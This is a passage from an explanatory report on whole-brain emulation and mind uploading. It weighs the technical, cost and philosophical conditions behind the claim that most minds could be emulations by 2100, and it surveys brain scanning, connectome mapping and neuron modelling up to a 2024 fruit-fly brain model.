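# Mind uploading: could most minds be immortal computer emulations by 2100?

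## The claim and the terms it uses

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a copy of a brain on a computer. Engineers would scan a brain finely enough to record its parts and their connections, build a software model from the scan, and run the model. A faithful enough model would behave like the original brain. This is usually called uploading when the brain belongs to a particular person and the copy keeps that person's memories and character. Nobody has been uploaded yet. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimated in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on whole-brain emulation.

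People can copy software, back it up and move it to new machines, so a mind that ran as software might have no fixed lifespan and might multiply much faster than humans do. These possibilities lead to the claim examined here, that by 2100 most minds could be computer emulations of brains and need never die. The claim combines several predictions, some about microscopes and computers and others about philosophy and economics, and any one of them could turn out false even if the rest were true.

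### Neurons, synapses, connectomes and plasticity

Neurons are the nerve cells that carry signals through the brain. A neuron receives input on branching projections called dendrites. If the input is strong enough, the cell fires, sending a brief electrical pulse (a spike) along a longer projection, the axon, towards other cells. One neuron influences another through a junction called a synapse. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire, and the strength of this effect varies a good deal between synapses.

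The standard figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. About 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex and about 69 billion are in the cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain and takes up a tenth of its volume. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the brain has 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, and give a firmer estimate of 164 trillion for the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex.

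The neuron count is less certain than its fame suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a study of four male brains and calculated that the data support only an average between 73 and 99 billion. The same calculation gives a range of 61 to 73 billion for a second study, of five elderly women, and nobody has explained the gap. The discrepancy doesn't matter here because the estimate for synapses is uncertain by a factor of ten, and how much detail a model needs at each synapse is even more uncertain.

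In this report, a connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, down to single synapses. Some writers also use the word for coarser maps of the links between brain regions. Biologists have complete connectomes for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons and 6,200 synapses, and for an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's.

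Plasticity refers to the changes in synapses and neurons that let a brain learn and remember. Synapses strengthen or weaken depending on how the cells on either side have been firing, and over longer periods connections grow and disappear. A scan for uploading has to capture the changes a lifetime has left, or the copy would lack the person's memories. The running emulation then has to keep changing in the same way. If its synapses were frozen, it might talk fluently about its childhood but never form a lasting memory of anything that happened after the scan.

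### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator is a program that lets one machine run software written for another by reproducing the other machine's inner operations. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap for the field, applies the term to brains. It defines a simulation as mimicking a system's outward results, and an emulation as mimicking the internal chain of cause and effect that produces them, at some suitable level of description.

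They also gave a strict version. Suppose a system has a state *x* that changes over time by a rule *f*, depending on its input *I*, and produces an output *O* by a rule *g*:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state *X* and rules *F* and *G*. It simulates the system if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the system if, in addition, *F* is the same rule as *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This excludes models that give the right outputs only because the output stage *G* compensates for internal workings quite different from the system's.

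Taken literally, this standard would make brains impossible to emulate. No scan is perfect, and even a network of three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that tiny initial differences between two copies grow until the copies behave differently. But brains are noisy, and people think well despite the noise. So Sandberg and Bostrom suggested requiring only that a model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulated person would then diverge from the original, but only by thinking and acting in ways the original might have.

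These definitions depend heavily on the phrase "at some suitable level of description". An emulator for an old computer copies what the processor and memory do with bits and ignores the voltages in the circuits, because the voltages make no difference to the program. Scientists have not settled whether brains have a comparable level or, if so, where it lies.

Zanichelli and colleagues adopted the same distinction in 2025 and illustrated it with a diary. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, would pick up a writer's style and opinions if it were trained on the writer's diary, and it might pass for the writer on familiar subjects. But if someone asked it about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent a plausible account. A true emulation would retrieve the memory from the copied brain structure that holds it, or report that it had none.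 The language model counts as a simulation because a diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain.

More recording would not obviously close the gap. Sandberg and Bostrom considered the suggestion that a complete record of a person's sights, sounds and actions could replace a brain scan. They estimated that such a lifetime record would contain less than 2×10^14 bits, while the brain has at least 10^14 synaptic strengths. That allows at most two bits per synapse, with none left to specify which neurons each synapse joins. Most of those bits would also describe the person's surroundings.

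Under the 2025 report's definition, a model counts as an emulation only if it is at least a "minimal brain emulation", which has five components: nearly all of the brain's neurons, an accurate connectome, a variety of cell types, at least a simple model of each neuron's firing, and a time resolution fine enough to capture individual spikes. A model can meet this standard and still resemble the brain poorly, because accuracy is measured separately. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by Schons, who co-wrote the report, adds plasticity and the influence of hormones to the requirements and notes that no existing model of any animal meets them all.

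The September 2025 report required a "whole brain" model to include at least 90 per cent of the neurons. A model of a human brain could meet that threshold while leaving out more than half of the cerebral cortex, because the cerebellum holds most of the neurons. The later web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), raised the requirement to 95 per cent of neurons across 95 per cent of brain volume, which largely prevents this. Both thresholds are meant for comparing research models, and someone hoping to be uploaded would presumably want a stricter one.

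### The 2008 roadmap and its assumptions

The idea predates the computers it relies on. Sandberg and Bostrom traced it to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brain cells one by one with synthetic parts, without a break in consciousness. Arthur C. Clarke put stored minds into a novel in 1956. The first careful technical analysis was a 1989 report by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, who thought the human brain's cellular connections could be completely analyzed within a few decades. The roboticist Hans Moravec popularized the idea in *Mind Children*, and in 1994 the economist Robin Hanson asked how minds that can be copied would affect wages and population.

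The roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, hosted by the university's Future of Humanity Institute. Merkle and Hanson took part, so the roadmap reflects the views of people already invested in the subject as well as those of specialists in brain scanning and neuroscience. It was meant to list the technologies that emulation would require, identify the main uncertainties, and suggest experiments to reduce them. Sandberg and Bostrom called it a first draft. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, reports that a group is preparing a substantially revised version.

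The roadmap sets out increasingly demanding levels of success. The lowest are a parts list, a complete scan, and a database that combines the two. The next are a model with generally brain-like activity, a model with the full range of human behaviour and learning, and then a model recognisably like one individual's brain, with most of that person's memories and skills. The top three are an emulation that can fill a human social role such as a job, one that is conscious in the way a human is, and one that really is a continuation of the original person. The roadmap includes these three for completeness but sets them aside as poorly understood and hard to test.

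For the rest, they stated what they were taking for granted:

- Computability: a computer can in principle calculate what the brain does, or, if some brain activity is beyond calculation, that activity has no effect on behaviour that matters.
- Non-organicism: builders need to understand the brain's components and how they interact, and can do without a theory of the whole.
- Scale separation: somewhere between atoms and the whole brain there is a level of detail below which the finer events can be ignored.
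- Component tractability: scientists can understand the parts at that level well enough to model them accurately.
- Simulation tractability: a computer that someone could actually build can run the resulting model.
- Brain-centredness: accurate behaviour requires the brain and some parts of the body, but not all of it.

Whole-brain emulation depends on scale separation, the assumption that there is some level of detail below which a simulation can ignore what happens. Turbulent fluids have no such level, so predicting the large swirls requires following the small ones too. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that emulation is infeasible if brains are like that. They listed eleven candidate levels, from broad functional modules down to quantum interactions, and expected one near the middle to be sufficient. If so, they thought, human emulation should be possible before mid-century.

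Their philosophical assumptions were weaker. They regarded physicalism, the view that everything about the mind depends on the physical world, as convenient but unnecessary. They thought an emulation able to hold a job would require no strong metaphysical assumptions. A conscious emulation, however, requires the assumption that the same mental state can occur in physically different systems. A closely related assumption is substrate independence, the thesis that the same mind or experience could occur in different materials, such as neurons or silicon.

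### What would have to be true

The claim about 2100 requires the top rung of that ladder, and it also requires most minds to be emulations by then. It is true only if four conditions hold.

1. A working human emulation exists well before 2100. Scanning, modelling and computing all have to succeed, and early enough for the numbers to build up afterwards. A first success in 2098 would leave two years for copies to overtake humanity.
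2. The emulation is conscious. If functionalism is right, and having a mind depends on how a system's states cause one another and not on what the system is made of, a good enough emulation should qualify. An emulation without experiences might still do useful work and answer questions about its past, but it would add nothing to the number of minds.
3. The emulation can last indefinitely. "Immortal" here means free of any built-in limit such as ageing; machines still break, and someone still has to pay for the electricity. Whether the person who was scanned gains anything is a further question, because the emulation might be a new individual who merely remembers that person's life.
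4. Emulations outnumber humans and all other digital minds. A digital mind is any mind that runs on a computer, whatever its origin, so conscious AI systems would count if there are any. A majority means beating both groups put together: with 10 billion humans and 30 billion other digital minds, there would have to be more than 40 billion emulations. Animals stay out of the count.

Because all of these conditions must hold, moderate confidence in each leaves rather little confidence in the whole claim. Someone who gave each condition a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones had been met, would give all of them together about a 24 per cent chance. The claim that most minds *could* be emulations is easier to defend than a forecast that they *will* be, but a possibility worth planning around still needs every condition to be reasonably likely. The technical literature mainly addresses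 whether a working emulation could exist. The 2007 workshop avoided philosophy and economics, and Zanichelli and colleagues left out consciousness and the preservation of personality.

The phrase "most future minds" is also ambiguous. It can mean most of the minds alive in 2100, or most of the minds that will live from now on.

| Condition | Most minds alive in 2100 | Most minds that will ever live |
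|---|---|---|
| A working human emulation | Needed well before 2100 | Needed eventually; 2100 is no deadline |
| Consciousness | Needed | Needed |
| Indefinite lifespan | Needed only for the word "immortal" | Needed only for the word "immortal" |
| A majority over humans and other digital minds | Needed on one date | Needed across the whole future |

Long life increases emulations' share of the minds that exist in 2100, because emulations that never die accumulate. In a count of everyone who will ever live, an emulation that runs for ten thousand years is still one mind, so the share depends on how many separate emulations are created compared with other minds.

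Neither reading implies the other. If the first human emulation ran in 2150, the claim about 2100 would be false, but the claim about the whole future might still come true. Conversely, emulations might be the majority in 2100 and then permanently lose that majority to digital minds not copied from brains.

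## Scanning a whole human brain

An emulation must start with a map detailed enough to show every synapse. Synapses are 200 to 800 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the thinnest axons are only about 50 nanometres wide. Researchers therefore want images whose voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, measure 10 to 20 nanometres on each side. A human brain has a volume of roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so a scan at 10 nanometres would contain about 1.2×10^21 voxels.

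Nobody has scanned a whole mammalian brain this finely. Researchers have mapped smaller brains by preserving the tissue, cutting it, imaging it, tracing the neurons with software and then correcting the software's mistakes.

### Preserving the tissue

Brain tissue begins to break down within minutes of losing its blood supply. Laboratories prevent this by pumping a fixative through the blood vessels, usually an aldehyde such as formaldehyde or glutaraldehyde. Aldehydes form chemical bridges between neighbouring proteins. These bridges lock the cell's structures in place and stop every process that keeps it alive.

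Fixed tissue still deteriorates slowly, which matters if a brain has to be stored for decades before it can be scanned. Freezing would halt the decay, but ice crystals tear cells apart. Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy introduced in 2015, avoids this damage by fixing the brain first. Technicians pump in glutaraldehyde, then raise the concentration of an antifreeze, ethylene glycol, over several hours until it reaches 65 per cent. They then cool the brain to −135 °C, which turns the fluid inside it to glass instead of ice. McIntyre and Fahy did this to rabbit and pig brains, rewarmed them and examined them under an electron microscope. They could still trace the neurons' branches, and the synapses were sharp.

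Nobody knows how to undo the fixation, so the method suits people who hope to be scanned rather than biologically revived. Neuroscientists disagree about how much of a person's memory such a brain retains. Most dying people also lack the healthy circulation that laboratory animals have up to the moment of fixation. Al Bayan's *تجربة ناجحة لحفظ الدماغ من التلف بعد الوفاة* (2026) reported an American company's announcement that it had preserved the fine structure of a brain after death, which set off a wide debate among scientists.

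### Electron microscopy

An ordinary light microscope blurs any detail finer than about 250 nanometres. Electron microscopes resolve details smaller than one nanometre, and they have produced nearly all existing synapse-level maps. But electrons do not travel far through tissue, so it has to be imaged in thin layers. In one approach, a machine cuts sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and the microscope sends a beam through each. In another, the microscope images the surface of a block, a knife or an ion beam removes a layer, and the cycle repeats. Technicians stain the tissue beforehand with heavy metals such as osmium to make cell membranes visible.

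The fastest machines split the beam into 91 smaller ones that scan side by side. They can record 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but Zanichelli and colleagues put the effective rate at 100 to 200 million after accounting for downtime and sample changes.

A whole human brain is far too big to fit in such a machine. Technicians would first have to cut it into slabs about a millimetre thick, and larger brains are harder to cut cleanly. Software would then have to match up every neuron that crosses a cut.

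Electron microscope images show where two neurons meet and how large the contact is, but very little about the molecules there. Those molecules strongly affect a synapse's strength, which depends on which chemical the first cell releases, how much it releases, and the number and type of receptors on the second cell. Size is a rough guide, since larger synapses tend to be stronger. Software can also infer some of the chemistry from the images. FlyWire, a project that mapped a female fly's brain, has assigned a main neurotransmitter to most of the brain's neurons this way. Receptor types, ion channels (the pores that control a neuron's electrical behaviour) and gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells, only about 2 nanometres wide) are much harder to identify.

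### Expansion microscopy

Expansion microscopy reveals finer detail by enlarging the tissue rather than improving the microscope. Technicians soak a thin slice of fixed brain in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, anchor the tissue to it, and loosen the proteins with heat or chemicals. When they add water, the gel swells and stretches the tissue evenly in all directions. Repeating the process with further gels can enlarge the slice about 24-fold, which makes a feature 15 nanometres wide large enough to see with a standard light microscope. One such protocol takes four to five days.

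In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues used a version called LICONN to trace neurons densely in mouse cortex and hippocampus. Their effective resolution was about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth. After human correction, their tracing was about as accurate as the best tracing from electron microscopy. They also attached fluorescent labels to chosen proteins, which let them tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones in the same images and locate gap junctions.

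Expansion microscopy is the better candidate for uploading because it can record structure and molecules together. But each label reveals only the protein it was designed for. Laboratories have labeled about 20 proteins in one piece of expanded tissue, and Schons warns that an accurate model of a neuron's activity might need hundreds. Nobody knows the minimum number needed. To find out which molecules predict how a synapse behaves, Zanichelli and colleagues propose recording from living mouse neurons, then measuring the receptors in those same neurons after death. Uneven swelling also distorts the map, and the distortion is harder to control in larger samples.

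LICONN's main weakness at present is speed. It recorded about 17 million voxels a second, roughly a tenth of the rate of a good electron microscope, but it used a far cheaper instrument.

X-rays are a third option. A collaboration of about ten synchrotrons (particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays) plans to image an entire human brain at 300 nanometres and has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute. At that speed, scanning a whole brain would take a little over two years. The images will show cells and long-range connections but not individual synapses. Improving the resolution from 300 to 10 nanometres would multiply the number of voxels by 27,000. X-ray microscopes have resolved single synapses, but only in small, specially prepared samples.

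### Why the scan destroys the brain

Every known method at this resolution requires a dead brain. Fixation kills the cells before imaging starts, and slicing or swelling then makes the damage irreversible. Instruments that work on living brains are far too coarse or cannot image deeply enough. Light scatters in tissue, so microscopes can follow individual cells only to a depth of about a millimetre. Magnetic resonance imaging can cover the whole brain, but even very fine scans have voxels about 100,000 nanometres wide, ten thousand times too large in each direction. X-rays penetrate deeply, but the doses needed for synaptic detail damage even fixed samples.

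A gentler method may still be possible, but the methods now known would end the biological life of anyone still alive when uploading began. They would also allow only one attempt per brain. If the team later found that the model needed a molecule nobody had labelled, it would have no intact brain to rescan. A sensible project would therefore scan many mice first and check that the resulting models worked.

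### Tracing neurons and correcting errors

Software first aligns the stack of images, correcting for tears and warping, and then identifies which voxels belong to which neuron. Neural networks trained on hand-traced examples perform most of this processing. Their two kinds of error are splitting one neuron into several pieces and merging pieces of different neurons into one.

Even a small error rate causes many tracing mistakes because axons are so long. An axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images taken 20 nanometres apart. If software had an independent 1 in 50,000 chance of losing the axon at each image, it would lose 63 per cent of such axons. Some human axons are much longer, running from the top of the brain to the lower spine.

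People find and fix the mistakes by inspecting the tracings, a job called proofreading. A fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes. One of the harder types of mouse neuron takes about 40 hours, even if the proofreader follows only the nearby branches. In the largest human sample, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron, although the slab was 0.17 millimetres thick and contained only parts of most cells. Even at 3.5 hours each, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for about 150 million people.

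PATHFINDER, a system that Google Research released in 2025, automates much of this. It proposes many ways of joining the traced fragments, and a second neural network, trained on thousands of human-verified neurons, scores each result on whether it has the shape of a real neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report an 84-fold increase in proofreading throughput on high-quality electron microscope images. Schons gives the resulting speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour.

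That is a huge gain for a mouse, but it still isn't enough for a human. At that speed, proofreading a cubic millimetre takes about 15,000 hours and a human brain takes 18 billion. At $10 an hour, a typical outsourced wage in the field, the human brain costs about $180 billion. A human scan needs software that leaves people almost nothing to correct. Software has improved so quickly that this seems reasonable to expect within decades, and many specialists told Schons they expected to solve proofreading soon.

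Protein barcodes address the same problem by making neurons easier to tell apart. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, uses viruses to deliver genes that cause each neuron to make its own random combination of marker proteins. Fluorescent antibodies then give each cell a distinctive colour code. If software loses track of an axon at a damaged section, it can search for the same code on the other side.

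The codes need not be unique. With 25 markers, each either present or absent, there are 2^25 combinations, about 34 million, so more than 2,000 neurons in a human brain would share each code. Most neurons with the same code would be far apart. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that only about 10 million neurons, slightly more than one in 10,000, would share a code with a neuron they were connected to.

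Delivering the barcodes is harder, because they need to reach nearly all of the brain's cells, and one of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches 5 to 20 per cent. The neurons also have to be alive to make the proteins, so someone who wanted a barcoded scan would need gene therapy throughout the brain before death, and brains already in storage can't be barcoded.

### What researchers have mapped

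| Animal | Tissue imaged at synaptic resolution | Neurons | State of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Whole nervous system, about ten individuals | About 300 each | Complete |
| Fruit fly, adult female | Whole brain | 139,255 | Complete (2024) |
| Fruit fly, adult male | Brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | Complete (2026) |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain, several individuals | More than 70,000 each | Traced by software; proofreading under way |
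| Mouse | 1 mm³ of visual cortex | About 120,000 | About 2 per cent proofread |
| Human | About 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | About 16,000 | About 100 neurons proofread |

The largest complete map so far is of a male fly's central nervous system. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) puts the reconstruction work at 44 person-years, which is about half an hour per neuron. The map covers the brain, the nerve cord (the fly's version of a spinal cord) and the intact neck between them, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs. They have already used such maps to build partial working models of the fly's brain.

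With two adult flies mapped, researchers can also compare individuals. The consortium found that just under 5 per cent of the male's brain neurons were absent from females or different in form, but 12 per cent of its neurons had different wiring. Modest differences in cells can affect wiring more widely, which is a reason to doubt that researchers could fill gaps in one person's scan with data from somebody else.

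The zebrafish will probably be the next animal to have its whole brain mapped. Researchers from Harvard, Google and Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, recorded the activity of 70,000 neurons in one larva and then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. In 2026, Schons expected the connectome to be finished that year. A programme funded by the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

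The human sample was one cubic millimetre of brain from a patient having surgery for epilepsy. A whole brain is about 1.2 million times larger, so the sample is about 0.00008 per cent of it. Zanichelli and colleagues give the share as 0.00007 per cent in one place, which is about right, and as 0.000001 per cent in another, which is far too small.

### Data, time and money

The human sample alone produced 1.4 petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). At 10 nanometres and two bytes per voxel, a whole brain would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a million petabytes). The world's total digital storage capacity in 2025 was about 16 zettabytes. One compression method shrinks such images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing, which would reduce a human scan to around 20,000 petabytes. To finish within a year, the microscopes would have to deliver about 5 terabits a second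 after compression. Particle physics experiments already handle more than that. Storing the data would be expensive but is unlikely to stop the project.

The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm in 1986 to about $100 in recent projects on small animals. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. To bring that down to $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about one cent.

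The price has dropped 165-fold in roughly 40 years and has to drop another 10,000-fold. At the same average pace it would reach one cent in the 2090s, too late for emulations to become the majority by 2100 unless they multiplied extremely fast. This projection is crude because it uses only two data points, from different species. It is too optimistic in one respect, since mammalian neurons are harder to trace than those of fish and flies. But most of the cost has been human labour, and PATHFINDER cut that 84-fold in a single step.

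Another way to estimate the cost is to count the microscopes needed. An electron microscope recording 200 million voxels a second would take about 190,000 years (6×10^12 seconds) to scan a human brain, so a five-year scan would need 38,000 microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues give a price of $0.5 million to $10 million for an advanced instrument, with a similar sum for maintenance over three to five years. At $1.3 million each plus maintenance, the total is about $100 billion. The fastest machines cost several million dollars each, so the total could be several times higher.

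LICONN, an expansion microscopy method, imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope running all year would cover 1.35 cubic millimetres, and a human brain would take about 890,000 microscope-years. But LICONN used a standard microscope that nobody had optimised for speed. Some light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a whole plane of tissue at once, record voxels about 56 times as fast, although so far at a resolution too coarse for tracing every neuron. If engineers could combine that speed with LICONN's resolution, the scan would take about 16,000 microscope-years. Buying 16,000 microscopes at $250,000 each and running them for one year would cost $4 billion.

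| Method | Microscope-years | Approximate cost of microscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 190,000 | $100 billion or more |
| Expansion microscopy at LICONN's speed | 890,000 | $220 billion for a one-year scan |
| Expansion microscopy, 56 times faster | 16,000 | $4 billion for a one-year scan |

Schons estimates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion, counting on advances such as expansion microscopy and automated proofreading. The match with the electron microscopy figure is a coincidence. He takes the cost of a first mouse connectome, which he puts in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and multiplies it by about 1,000, assuming today's prices for microscopes, storage and everything else. His mouse figure is far below a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. The trust put imaging a mouse brain at $200 million to $300 million and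 proofreading it at another $7 billion to $21 billion.

Most of the gap between $4 billion and $100 billion comes from what each figure includes. The $4 billion buys microscopes that nobody has yet demonstrated. It leaves out the laboratory work on more than a million blocks of tissue, the antibodies, the computing, and the storage. Storage alone could cost over $4 billion a year at ordinary cloud prices, even after compression. Additional rounds of labelling would also mean imaging the same tissue again. Schons's figure covers the whole process but assumes that nothing gets cheaper between the mouse and the human, which is unlikely for a project decades away. If the faster optics work and software takes over the proofreading, the low tens of billions of dollars seems a fair guess for a first scan, and governments have paid for projects of that size.

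Later scans would cost less because the microscopes would already be there, but Schons estimates that each would still cost tens of billions of dollars at today's prices. Unless the cost falls by a factor of thousands, very few people could be scanned, and a large population of emulations would have to be mostly copies of them.

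## Turning a brain map into a working model

A connectome might show that one neuron has twelve synapses onto another, but it doesn't record the activity that passes through them. To simulate the brain from it, programmers have to add a rule for how each neuron responds to its inputs, and a value for every quantity in that rule. Neuroscientists have good candidates for the rule, but most of the values are missing because today's scans don't reveal them.

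### The simplest spiking neuron

Models of whole brains usually rely on the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It treats a cell as a single point that adds up its input, gradually loses what it has added up, and fires when the total gets high enough. Between spikes, the voltage follows one equation:

τ dv/dt = −v(t) + R I(t)

Here *v(t)* is the voltage across the cell's membrane at time *t*, measured from its resting level. *I(t)* is the current arriving from synapses, and *R* is the membrane's resistance. *R* times *I* is the voltage the cell would settle at if the current stayed constant, and the time constant τ sets how quickly it gets there. The term −*v* is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest. When *v* reaches a threshold, the program records a spike, returns *v* to a reset value and delivers a pulse of current to every neuron downstream.

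*A neural algorithm for Drosophila linear and nonlinear decision-making*, a model of how flies choose between visual patterns, sets the threshold to 0.1, the reset value to 0 and τ to 20 (in most such models, the unit is milliseconds). If a steady input makes *R* times *I* equal to 0.2, the voltage starts at zero and follows 0.2(1 − e^(−t/20)), reaching the threshold after about 14 milliseconds. The neuron then fires, its voltage resets to zero and the cycle repeats, giving about 72 spikes a second. At 0.11, the neuron would fire only 21 times a second. At 0.09, the voltage would level off just below the threshold and the neuron would never fire, so a modest error in one number can stop a neuron from firing.

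In a network, the current into a neuron is the sum of the pulses from all the cells that connect to it, each multiplied by the strength of the connection. Inhibitory connections count as negative. The connectome shows which connections exist, and the number and size of the synapses give a rough idea of their strength. Modellers still have to find or guess:

- each cell's resistance, time constant and threshold
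- how much current a synapse of a given size passes, and for how long
- the effects of neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of cells respond
- what every neuron was doing at the moment the model starts
- the rules by which synapses change with experience

Chemical signals can also travel between neurons that share no synapse. Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the head of the worm *C. elegans* with light and watched the others respond, covering 23,433 pairs of cells. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring diagram, because of signalling outside synapses, which even a perfect map of the synapses would not show.

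### Ion channels and branches

Real neurons produce a spike by letting charged atoms through the ion channels in their membranes. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described this process in the giant axon of the squid:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na(V − E_Na) − g_K(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

*C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The three *g* terms measure how easily current flows through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak, and each *E* is the voltage at which the corresponding current stops. The sodium and potassium *g* terms change with voltage, according to further equations. A rise in voltage opens sodium channels, which raises the voltage further, until the potassium channels open and bring it down. These equations generate the spike, whereas in the integrate-and-fire model the programmer adds it as a rule.

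Modellers can also divide the cell into compartments, short segments of dendrite or axon that each have their own voltage and channels, with current flowing between neighbours. A dendrite can then produce a local spike, and two inputs can have a different effect when they arrive on the same branch than when they arrive on separate branches. An integrate-and-fire neuron can't represent these effects because it pools all its inputs. Some detailed models have thousands of compartments per cell, although two to five may be enough for many purposes.

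Each added channel or compartment needs its own parameter values. Schons estimates that even a single digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of parameters, and that detailed ones often have millions. If most of those are guesses, the detailed model may well be less accurate than a simple one. To find out how much detail is enough, researchers have to build models at several levels of detail and compare them with living brains.

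### Fitting the model to recordings

The best way to measure a single neuron is to seal a glass electrode onto it, inject current and record the voltage. Researchers then look for parameter values that make the model neuron respond in the same way. They first did this by hand and later used genetic algorithms, which generate many sets of values, keep the ones that fit best, mix and alter them, and repeat. Some recent simulators use gradient descent, the method that trains artificial neural networks. It calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the mismatch between the model and the recording, then adjusts all the parameters to reduce it.

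A good fit doesn't guarantee the right values. In the integrate-and-fire equation, doubling *R* and halving every current leaves the voltage exactly the same. That ambiguity is harmless, but in a large network two sets of values can match everything researchers recorded and still predict different activity afterwards. The Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, had this problem with a model of part of the mouse's visual cortex that had about 52,000 detailed neurons. Its builders adjusted the connections until the firing rates matched recordings from live mice. A later study found that the model produced the wrong flow of current at different depths of the cortex. To correct this, the researchers had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from other areas.

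More recordings would narrow the possibilities, particularly if researchers switched individual neurons on or off and watched the effects. But nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once while resolving single spikes. With existing methods, covering more neurons means recording more slowly.

| Animal | Neurons recorded at once | Measurements per second |
|---|---|---|
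| Roundworm | About half of 300 | About 2 |
| Zebrafish larva | 70,000 to 80,000 of about 100,000 | About 1 |
| Fruit fly | Nearly the whole brain, but too blurred to separate every cell | 28 |
| Mouse | About 1 million of 70 million | 2 |
| Human | About 100 of 86 billion | Thousands |

The animal recordings in the table rely on calcium imaging, in which genetically modified neurons glow when active. The glow changes too slowly to show individual spikes in many cells. Newer indicators respond to voltage directly, and one team used them to record 25,000 to 33,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva 200 times a second, though it has so far presented data from only one fish. The human figure comes from electrodes that surgeons inserted during operations, usually for 10 to 20 minutes.

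Small transparent animals may soon pass the 90 per cent mark, but mammals probably won't, because most of the brain lies too deep for microscopes to follow single cells. Most of the parameters for a human emulation would therefore have to come from the dead, scanned brain. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how structure relates to function in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both, and then applying that relation to larger brains. Some evidence suggests this could work. Holler and colleagues recorded the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, examined the same synapses under an electron microscope, and found that size reliably predicted strength. But they studied only one type of tissue and one property. Schons calls the general approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

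Another option is to ignore the biology and train an artificial neural network to predict neural activity from past activity. Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and could predict a worm's neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. They estimate that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from some 8,400 worms. Even if it worked, such a network would be a simulation, since its parts need not correspond to the worm's neurons and synapses.

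### Worms and fish

The worm is the usual example of the field's embarrassingly slow progress, since it still has no working emulation even though biologists published its wiring in 1986. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, linked a model of the nervous system to a simulated body and achieved basic crawling. Signals ran from the neurons to the muscles with no sensory feedback. The builders had measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so they borrowed others from different species.

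BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, went further. It represents 136 of the worm's neurons with many compartments each and 14 types of ion channel. The team checked five neurons against electrode recordings and assigned values to the rest according to their function. An optimisation program then adjusted the synapses to make the network's activity resemble calcium recordings. The team connected the network to a soft body with 96 muscles, whose movements change what the worm senses. The virtual worm zigzagged towards an attractive chemical much as real worms do, and removing its synapses or the branches of its neurons impaired its movement. This is progress, but the model has fewer than half of the worm's neurons and one main behaviour, and its neural activity resembles the recordings partly because the program fitted it to them.

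In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the doctoral student Davy Deng concludes that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. The worm's history supports that, but it is weaker evidence against emulation in general, because the missing recordings are unusually hard to get. Schons points out that a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second and its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow. Many of its neurons also use graded voltages instead of spikes, and it depends heavily on signalling outside synapses. A fish or a fly could be easier, despite having hundreds of times as many neurons.

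Results from zebrafish give some support to this. Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in the part of a larva's brainstem that holds the eyes steady. They turned the map into a very simple model, using synapse counts as connection strengths. The model correctly predicted how sensitivity to eye position varied across groups of neurons in 20 other fish. So wiring can be enough to predict a lot about a small circuit with a single well-understood job.

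### The 2024 fly model

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) ran the most impressive test of wiring alone in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They modeled the adult fly's brain with more than 127,000 integrate-and-fire neurons and about 50 million synapses. Each connection's strength was its synapse count multiplied by a single number used for the whole brain. They inferred from each neuron's likely transmitter whether it excited or inhibited others.

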